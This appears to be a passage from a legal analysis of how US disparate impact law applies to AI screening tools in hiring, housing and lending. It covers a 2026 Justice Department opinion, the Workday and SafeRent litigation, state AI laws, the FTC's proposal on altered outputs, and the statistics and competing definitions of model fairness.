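The parallel with Title VII is plain, since both statutes cover results and can push those who must comply towards using race. But part of Alito's reasoning does not apply easily to Title VII. He relied on Congress's limited power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only intentional discrimination in voting. For private employers, Congress based Title VII on its power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. His reasoning applies more strongly to state employers, because Congress covered them under its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. The former EEOC leaders make a different point, that Louisiana had deliberately drawn a district by race, whereas an impact claim usually challenges a neutral hiring practice. These are good reasons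 for a court to treat Title VII differently, but the majority's hostility to race-based compliance may well extend to it.

The FTC also objects that the rule may protect only minorities and women, which would itself be unequal treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel, relying on *Griggs* and *Ames*, concludes that white and male workers can bring disparate impact claims under Title VII on the same terms as everyone else. If the Office is right, this objection fails for employment.

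### The Justice Department's three limits

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate impact provisions is unconstitutional. It offered a narrower reading that would keep the provisions constitutional, under which a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the opinion more broadly, as declaring disparate impact liability itself unconstitutional.

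The Office took the idea of an "evidentiary tool" for finding hidden intent from Scalia's concurrence. Scalia had raised it only as a possible defence of the statute, and he doubted that it fitted because Title VII has no exception for employers who acted in good faith. The Office tries to answer that objection with three changes that make it much easier for employers to defend themselves and harder for plaintiffs to prove their case.

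Business necessity becomes easy to prove, because an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office also presumes that common requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. Duke Power would probably have won under this standard, since its vice president testified that the requirements would improve the workforce. The Office cites *Inclusive Communities* to support its claim that a practice need only be a "reasonable" way to achieve a "valid" interest. On the cited page, Kennedy wrote that defendants may keep a policy "if they can prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest". The word "reasonable" comes from an earlier part of the same sentence, about measuring job performance.

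Plaintiffs must also prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and plead facts showing this at the start of the case. This is the least controversial limit, because Congress already requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice that causes the gap. The Office's exclusion of "external factors" is the difficult part. The *Griggs* Court held Duke Power responsible for requiring a diploma, even though fewer Black workers in North Carolina had diplomas because of the schools, which the company did not run. If an AI screener marks down applicants from a postcode where most people left school early, a strict version of this limit would let the employer blame the local schools.

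Finally, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses a free improvement probably wanted the disparity, while one who refuses a costly improvement probably did not. If the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. This standard is hard to meet for AI models, because an alternative model may be slightly less accurate on one test and slightly more accurate on another, which would make its effectiveness debatable.

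The former EEOC leaders mainly criticize the low bar for business necessity. They argue that presuming tests to be job-related contradicts a statute that requires employers to demonstrate it, and that the change would let employers use AI tools they had never checked for relevance to the job. They also object that the Office relied on a single justice's concurrence and disregarded the *Ricci* majority, which had reconciled Title VII's disparate treatment and disparate impact provisions without striking either down.

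Lawyers disagree slightly about whom the opinion binds. The Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* describes such opinions as binding on the whole executive branch, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes this one as binding only on the EEOC, which requested it. On either view, it does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or states. The Justice Department announced that businesses could now use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because outcomes differ, but it cannot guarantee this. The National Women's Law Center (2026) warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on a written opinion of the EEOC, but this opinion came from the Justice Department.

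The Office left age discrimination out of its analysis because courts do not apply strict scrutiny to age. So an employer's lawyer could not use that analysis to answer a claim that an AI screener rejects too many people over 40.

Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough, because Congress wrote the impact rule into Title VII in 1991. The Court would have to strike down that provision or adopt a narrow reading like the Office's.

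### Four ways to respond to a gap in a model

In the first section's example, the firm's screener passes 200 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Suppose the firm has exactly 300 interview places, so any change that gives places to some applicants takes them from others. The law treats the firm's options very differently.

| What the firm does | Example | Position under Title VII |
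|---|---|---|
| Measures outcomes by group | Finds selection rates of 40% and 20% | Lawful |
| Chooses between models by their disparity | Picks a model that passes 170 white and 130 Black applicants | Probably lawful before the model is in use; contested |
| Uses group data in training | Penalises the model for racial gaps while it learns | Contested, with more risk |
| Sets different cut-offs by group | Lowers the pass mark for Black applicants | Barred |

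Counting results by race doesn't change anyone's chances, but the Office of Legal Counsel objects to it in footnote 13 of the opinion. The 1978 guidelines require a validation study only when a practice has an adverse impact. The Office argues that an employer often cannot know whether a practice has one without first running a disparate impact study, and that the guidelines therefore inject race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice.

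This description is accurate, but it is a weak constitutional objection because looking at a number does not treat any applicant differently. The Office does not claim that measurement is illegal. It accepts that statistical disparities can help prove intentional discrimination, and using them as evidence requires calculating them. The footnote is better understood as an argument against the government requiring the count. Labour economists and lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg advise employers to keep measuring.

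Suppose the firm trains a second model without postcodes. It predicts job performance as well as the first, and it would pass 170 white and 130 Black applicants. The model doesn't use race in its scores, and it applies the same rule to everyone. But the firm picked it because of its racial results, and 30 fewer white applicants will get interviews than under the first model.

Kennedy's passage on test design in *Ricci* supports the firm if it chooses its model before scoring applicants. If it has already told people that they passed and then reruns the process with the second model, its position is much closer to New Haven's, and it needs a strong basis in evidence. Many cases will fall between these because firms often retrain their models. A firm that switches models in March for applicants who apply in April has the stronger argument, because it takes no result away from anyone.

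The Office takes the stricter view that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. One of the two authorities it cites is Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about a selective high school in Virginia. The Office's position is also hard to reconcile with its own third limit, under which an employer who refuses an equally effective model with a smaller gap may be liable. The only reason to prefer that model is its smaller gap, so the employer could be liable for refusing it and, on the stricter view, for choosing it.

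*Callais* partly supports the firm. Alito wrote that section 2 would still apply if, for example, a state's mapping software produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected them all without a legitimate reason. A court could recognize such a case only by comparing the maps' racial results. But the Court required challengers to draw their own maps without using race as a criterion. If judges applied that rule to hiring, a plaintiff could compare models by their disparity but could not use race to build them.

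A developer can use each person's race during training to penalise the model when its selection rates differ between racial groups. The finished model need not take an applicant's race as an input. It applies the same formula to everyone, but race helped to set the formula's weights. Title VII makes an employment practice unlawful if race was "a motivating factor", even alongside others, so a rejected white applicant has a stronger argument here than against a firm that merely chose between two models.

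Legal scholars disagree about whether such methods should be treated as affirmative action. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), treats them that way and concludes that the law leaves room for them, despite *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), objects that calling a method affirmative action concedes that it discriminates against white people and needs special justification. She would first ask whether a given use of race discriminates at all, and she argues that many design choices do not, such as steps that correct a model's errors about Black applicants.

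Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), defends a more direct use of race. She argues that the law sometimes allows an algorithm to consider a person's race, for instance to decide which other inputs are informative about that person. A similar example with sex is a gap in work history that predicts poor performance for men but usually reflects childcare for women. A model that knew each applicant's sex could count the gap only for men, and might be more accurate for both. In hiring, this approach is riskier than the methods Bent and Kim discuss, because two people with identical records would get different scores.

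All three wrote before the 2023 admissions decision. That decision probably hurts Bent's argument most, because a defence based on affirmative action now depends on two Supreme Court precedents, from 1979 and 1987, that the Office suggests later cases have undercut. Kim's approach does not rely on those precedents, but it requires judges to accept that using race to fix an error is different from using it to favour someone. The Supreme Court has not addressed that distinction for a trained model.

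**Setting different cut-offs.** In 1991, Congress banned employers from using different cut-offs by race in hiring and promotion. The ban applies even if the firm has strong evidence that the score underrates Black applicants, though the firm could still retrain the model to predict better for everyone. Congress also forbade employers to "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests because of race.

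Congress did not define an employment-related test with AI in mind, so a firm might argue that a model ranking CVs is not one. That argument would help the firm little, because using a different pass mark for each race is also ordinary disparate treatment. It is disparate treatment in housing and credit too, although those statutes have no special clause about scores. The ban on altering test results by race could matter more for training methods. A white applicant might argue that penalizing racial disparities during training alters the results just as a second cut-off would. The firm would answer that there were no results to alter until the model was finished.

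### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules chosen for racial reasons. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, about admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that pupils qualify for a lottery through standardised tests, but need higher scores if they attend more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated. A parents' group alleges that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils, while the district calls it a colourblind lottery.

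The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still received a larger share of places than their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide only whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group received a smaller share of places than its share of applicants. The parents' lawyers argue that such a rule would let a government "set specific racial targets, hit them, and avoid even an inquiry" into its intent.

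The choice of baseline could determine whether white applicants can bring an equal protection claim over the screener. Suppose a city uses it and switches to the second model. White people make up 50% of the applicants, and their share of interviews falls from 67% to 57%. If the Court answers yes, and courts apply the rule to hiring, white applicants could not bring the claim, even if an official had written in an email that too many white people were getting through. If the Court answers no, they could cite the fall and the email, but they would still have to prove that the city meant to disadvantage them.

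Neither answer would decide whether the impact provisions of Title VII are constitutional, or whether wanting a smaller racial gap counts as a discriminatory purpose, which is the main dispute about choosing between models. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group, points out that a lower court could still uphold the Maryland policy after a ruling for the parents. The group worries that some justices will go beyond the question and write about race-neutral diversity policies in general.

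The effect on private employers would be only indirect, because the Equal Protection Clause does not bind them. They are subject to Title VII, which protects individuals, so a white applicant who can prove that a firm rejected her because of her race has a claim even if white applicants as a group did better than other groups.

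## Which outcome-based claims against AI systems survive?

Trial judges have applied disparate impact law to AI systems despite the constitutional objection. Private plaintiffs have survived motions to dismiss in hiring, housing and insurance cases, and one group won a settlement that changed a product nationwide. Most of these victories came early in the case, when a plaintiff needs only plausible allegations. The largest case, against the software company Workday, is now reaching the stage where the plaintiffs must produce evidence.

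### Mobley v. Workday

Employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there.

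Mobley alleged disparate impact based on race, age and disability, and intentional discrimination based on race and age. He sued Workday rather than the employers, so he first had to show that the federal statutes cover a software vendor. The statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that an employer makes an outside firm its agent by handing over a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, and that the statutes do not distinguish software from a person reading CVs. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which takes no part in choosing whom to hire when an employer uses the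 program to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin dismissed the alternative claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers who use it knowing. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, apparently nobody would be liable. The gap is narrower for disparate impact, since an employer can be liable without knowing how its tool works.

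Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing about an effect does not amount to intending it. A vendor therefore does not commit intentional discrimination merely by measuring a racial gap and leaving it in place.

Mobley's evidence was thin at this point. Lin compared his rejections to a single employer turning away more than 100 qualified applicants who shared his protected traits. The comparison is generous, because 100 rejections of one person might reflect something in his CV unrelated to race, age or disability. A proper test would compare pass rates between groups, but Mobley had no access to that data. Lin allowed him to rely on the number and timing of the rejections, his allegations about biased training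 data, and published research on similar tools.

### Can millions of applicants sue together?

Group suits over age discrimination proceed as collective actions, which people must opt into, whereas a class action for damages or back pay normally includes people unless they opt out. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley met as a "low bar", and Lin can revisit the decision after the evidence has been gathered.

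Lin reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that everyone in the group shares the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. Applicants had different qualifications and employers gave the recommendations different weight, but those differences did not change the question. When Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to leave people uninformed.

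Workday then argued that the age statute's impact rule protects only existing employees. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have read it that way. Lin disagreed in March 2026, and HR Dive (2026) reports that she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the rule covers applicants, even though courts no longer have to defer to that view. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling is vulnerable on a later appeal because Congress added applicants to the matching clause of Title VII in 1972 but never did so in the age statute.

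The plaintiffs are also suing under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday objected that this law should not cover people outside California who apply for jobs in other states and countries (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Lin rejected the objection in June 2026 because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026), she also held a vendor directly liable for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable. If higher courts agree, California's disparate impact rule could protect applicants across the country from any vendor based in the state, even if the Supreme Court narrowed Title VII.

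Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, claim that the tools treat medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify class actions. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, according to the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026). These totals indicate the scale of the software's use but not how many applications an AI feature scored.

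Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

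That argument relies on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. The Court added that a biased test given to every applicant would be different. The plaintiffs compare Workday's AI to such a test, while Workday compares its customers to the managers. The plaintiffs' comparison fits a single model that scores everyone the same way quite well, but it fits three tools with hundreds of configurations less well, so Lin may have to consider narrower classes for each feature.

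Workday's objections to the evidence may weaken the plaintiffs' case more. It says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs still lack the comparison by age that a disparate impact claim starts from. They might estimate ages from graduation years, though Workday would surely dispute the estimates.

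Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether any Workday tool produces a disparity, and Workday denies that its tools use or identify protected traits.

### SafeRent and other private suits

The tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a similar case. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the landlord's minimum of 443. She sent references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

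Louis and another tenant sued in 2022, alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders. They argued that SafeRent relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. This argument challenges the score's validation as well as its unequal outcomes, because old credit card debt predicts less about missed rent when a public agency pays most of the rent. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, but the management company's email shows why that defense was weak on these facts. In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing claims to proceed.

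SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. The company agreed to stop showing its score in certain cases, including when an applicant uses a voucher, and to have any new score for those applicants validated by an outside expert whom the plaintiffs accept. The settlement does not bind other courts or establish that the score was unlawful, but it changed SafeRent's reports across the country.

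The Justice Department and HUD filed a brief supporting the SafeRent tenants, and the EEOC backed Mobley when Workday tried to get his case dismissed. Those agencies are now withdrawing from disparate impact, so later plaintiffs will probably have to make the same arguments without their support.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in 2022 over the algorithms it allegedly used to pick out claims for extra scrutiny. She relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners, in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. A federal judge dismissed part of the case in 2023 but let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. A survey cannot show that an algorithm caused the difference, but this one was enough to get Huskey access to State Farm's records.

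Other plaintiffs have sued the company that used the AI tool, as Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* notes. Arshon Harper, for example, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan in August 2025 over about 150 job applications, alleging that screening software made by iCIMS had marked him down because of proxies for race. Suing Sirius XM avoids the dispute over agents because it is plainly an employer. But a win against one employer would leave the same software in use elsewhere.

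The plaintiffs suing the hiring company Eightfold rely on consumer reporting law instead of disparate impact. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without the applicants' knowledge or consent. They do not have to prove a gap in outcomes between groups, but they also cannot use consumer reporting law to make Eightfold reduce one.

### State rules based on outcomes

States have their own anti-discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot repeal. Some now apply them expressly to AI.

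| State | Measure | Can an unintended effect break the law? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Disparate impact rule, December 2025 | Yes | The state and private plaintiffs |
| Illinois | AI amendment to the Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes, on its wording | The state and private plaintiffs |
| Massachusetts | Consumer protection law, used against the lender Earnest in 2025 | Yes, in the attorney general's view | The state and private plaintiffs |
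| Colorado | AI Act of 2024, since repealed | Yes, if the company failed to take reasonable care | The attorney general only |
| Colorado | Replacement law, due on 1 January 2027 | Not under this law | The attorney general only |

New York City and California also have rules on testing hiring tools for bias.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, eight months after Trump's order. The rule covers employment, housing, lending and other fields, and lists automated hiring tools among the practices that can break the law. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents home lenders, sued over the rule in September 2026. Striking down only the rule might not help lenders much, because New Jersey courts had accepted disparate impact claims under the underlying statute long before the rule was written. A ruling that federal law overrides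 the state's disparate impact standard would help them more, since it could also defeat claims brought directly under the statute.

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Unlike Title VII, the clause on effects has no express business necessity defence, so courts will have to decide whether "discrimination" already implies one. If it does not, an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes between groups even when the test that produced them accurately predicts job performance.

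Illinois also forbids employers from using zip codes "as a proxy" for a protected group. Using something *as* a proxy suggests a purpose, so this may not cover the screener from the first section, which nobody designed to penalise zip codes. The applicants would have a better claim under the clause on effects.

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A borrower with a good income and a clean record could lose points because other former students had defaulted. Campbell also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and said Earnest had failed to test its models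 for disparate impact.

Earnest admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Campbell relied on both the federal credit statute and the state's consumer protection law. Because the CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026, a similar case would have to rest more heavily on state law. No judge ruled on her theory, so another lender could still contest it.

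Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further than any of these because it required companies to look for problems in advance. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differential "treatment or impact". Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's effects every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The standard was negligence, so a company that took reasonable care would not have broken the Act even if its system produced a disparity.

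Business groups complained about the cost, and the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The Justice Department joined the suit on equal protection grounds, objecting that the Act pressed companies to avoid unequal results while exempting uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

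Colorado repealed the Act in May, before any court had ruled on those claims. The replacement keeps the duties to tell people about automated decisions, explain adverse ones, and let people correct errors and ask for human review. It drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes and the annual assessments. A rejected applicant should therefore learn more about her own case, but the new law doesn't require anyone to check whether Black applicants as a group do worse. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI.

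### The federal effort to displace state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to replace what he called a patchwork of state AI laws with a single national policy. He singled out Colorado, writing that its Act might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In the order, he created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Congress could override the state laws by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

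Trump also directed the FTC to explain how its existing ban on deceptive business practices might override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) responded with a proposed policy statement, which both its commissioners approved for comment. The Commission argues that people who use an AI system reasonably believe its developer has tried to make it accurate and objective, partly because developers advertise it that way. A developer that secretly distorts the results to serve an ideological aim may therefore be deceiving them. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the Commission applies this reasoning to companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state laws. It concludes that the federal scheme overrides a state law requiring such changes to the extent that the two conflict.

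The argument has some force when a company gives up accuracy and hides it. Suppose a vendor advertises that its screener ranks applicants by expected job performance, then quietly moves some of them up the list to satisfy a state regulator. An employer that paid for the ranking could fairly say it was misled. But many ways of reducing a disparity do not make a model less accurate. The second model from the previous section predicts job performance as well as the first, so choosing it deceives nobody. The first model's scores are also predictions, and they are not more truthful just because the developer produced them first.

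The claim that the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state law is weaker. A vendor that makes its system somewhat less accurate to reduce a disparity can tell its customers so. It then complies with the state law and deceives no one, which leaves little conflict between that law and the FTC Act. The statement would also only explain how the FTC intends to use its powers, and judges would decide for themselves whether the Act overrides a state statute.

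Opposition to the proposal extended beyond supporters of disparate impact law. State attorneys general objected, and so did the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that generally favours free markets. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The proposal covers both credit models and chatbots, but accuracy is easier to define for a credit model, whose predictions a lender can compare with later repayments, than for a chatbot answering a political question.

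The FTC's proposed statement used Colorado's 2024 Act as its main example, but Colorado had already repealed the Act when the proposal appeared, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would fit the New Jersey rule poorly, because that rule covers decisions made by people as well as by software, and an employer can comply with it by justifying an accurate model without altering any output.

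### What private suits cannot reach

A person has to suspect discrimination before suing over it. Mary Louis could see her score because it was on the landlord's screening report. People who apply for jobs through Workday generally see only a rejection, or hear nothing. Workday says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Workday offers this as a reason to doubt their claims, but the similarity also shows how little an applicant can learn from a rejection. The plaintiffs needed a court order even to get the list of employers using the features. In 2025 Workday tried to leave out customers of HiredScore, the product that includes Spotlight and Fetch, but HR Dive reports that Lin ordered it to produce the list anyway.

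Arbitration keeps other disputes out of court. Many loan and employment contracts require customers or workers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court has upheld such terms even when they rule out group claims. Federal law forbids arbitration requirements in home mortgages but not in most car loans, which widens the gap between the rights of mortgage and car borrowers. Public agencies can still go to court. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a worker's arbitration agreement does not bind the EEOC, which never signed it, but this matters much less once the EEOC stops bringing disparate impact cases.

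Each person's loss is often too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Employers using Workday made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. If a biased score cut an applicant's chance of getting a $50,000 job from 8% to 6%, she would lose about $1,000 in expected pay over a year, far less than the cost of having an expert analyse the model. She would also struggle to prove that she would have got the job, and Title VII allows no compensatory damages for disparate impact. Group suits make such cases affordable by spreading the expert's fee over thousands of people. If Lin breaks up the age collective after the March hearing, each of the more than 15,000 people who joined it would have to continue alone or drop the claim.

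## How is a disparity in a model's decisions measured?

A disparate impact claim against a model starts with a count of how many people in each group applied and how many got the favourable outcome. Two divisions turn the counts into a measure of the gap:

- Selection rate = number selected ÷ number of applicants
- Adverse impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

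Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The screener from the first section passes 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, so its ratio is 0.5. The second model, trained without postcodes, passes 34% and 26%, so its ratio is 0.76. Switching to the second model would narrow the gap considerably, but the ratio would still be below four-fifths.

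### Could the gap be chance?

A low ratio can be bad luck, especially when few people applied. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level, which courts typically use.

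Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 men and 105 of 500 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the overall rate is 405 ÷ 1,500, or 27%. The standard error of the gap is 2.4 percentage points, so the 9-point gap gives a z-score of about 3.7. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Two other hypothetical employers show how the tests can disagree.

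| Selected | Adverse impact ratio | z | Likely range of the true gap (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 and 105 of 500 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 4 to 14 points |
| 6 of 20 and 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.6 | −22 to +42 points |
| 30,000 of 100,000 and 29,000 of 100,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 | 0.6 to 1.4 points |

The second employer has the lowest ratio, but there is almost no evidence that the disparity is real. If it had picked one more person from the smaller group, the two rates would have been equal. Even if every applicant had the same 30% chance of selection, the smaller group's ratio would fall below 0.8 about 35% of the time. With 1,000 and 500 applicants, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The z-test is imprecise for such small numbers, so statisticians prefer Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the eight selections could have fallen between the groups. By that test, a split at least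 this uneven would occur 68% of the time if group made no difference to selection.

The third employer's gap, by contrast, is almost certainly real, but it is only one percentage point. The z-test can't be used to decide whether a gap that size matters. It makes a small difference to any single applicant's chances, but it means about 1,000 fewer selections in one group. The range in the last column is more useful than either test alone because it shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it.

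The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, allow a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule to count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, and the employer can then add evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. Descriptions of the rule as a rigid 80% line omit these exceptions, which are in the same paragraph as the rule. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, so the four-fifths rule has no official role in the main age claim against Workday.

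The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a bank approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But the bank refuses 2% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, so Black applicants are five times as likely to be refused. When most applicants are approved, a tester who reports only the approval ratio will miss this difference in refusals.

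### Three meanings of a fair model

Comparing selection rates does not show whether the people selected were suitable. Researchers therefore use several definitions of fairness, and the three most common ones conflict with each other.

Demographic parity means that two groups have equal selection rates. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between the two rates the demographic disparity. Error rates are equal when suitable applicants are equally likely to pass whichever group they belong to, and unsuitable applicants are also equally likely to pass in either group. Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in each group. If the model gives some applicants a 70% chance of doing the job well, about 70% of them do, in both groups. When the model only passes or fails applicants, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of those who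 pass turn out to be suitable in each group.

In this example, two groups of 100 people apply for a job. The base rate, the share of a group who would do the job well, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Each of the three screeners below passes 50 people from group A, 40 of whom would do the job well. The screeners differ in whom they pass from group B.

| The screener equalises | Passed from B | Adverse impact ratio | Suitable people who pass (A, B) | Unsuitable people who pass (A, B) | Suitable share of those passed (A, B) |
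|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 32, of whom 16 suitable | 0.64 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
| Suitable share of those passed | 20, of whom 16 suitable | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
| Selection rates | 50, of whom 20 suitable | 1.00 | 80%, 100% | 20%, 38% | 80%, 40% |

Engineering cannot remove the conflict, because it follows from an identity. Within a group, the odds that someone who passes is suitable equal the odds before screening, multiplied by the pass rate of suitable people and divided by the pass rate of unsuitable people. Group A starts at odds of 1 to 1 and group B at 1 to 4. Equal error rates multiply both odds by the same number, here 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which gives 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Multiplying two different odds by the same number cannot make them equal. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the screener never passes an unsuitable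 person.

Demographic parity has the same problem. The third screener passes every suitable person in group B, then passes 30 unsuitable people from that group to fill the remaining places.

The legal test starts from demographic parity but allows some gap, set by the four-fifths rule or a significance test. The first and second screeners would therefore both face a claim, and the second has the wider gap. The next step is to compare scores with job performance. Under the guidelines, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in performance on the job. This standard is close to calibration, so the second screener probably has the best defence of the three, even though it has the worst adverse impact ratio. Equal error rates have no settled role at either step, though a plaintiff can offer unequal ones as evidence that a screener works badly for her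 group.

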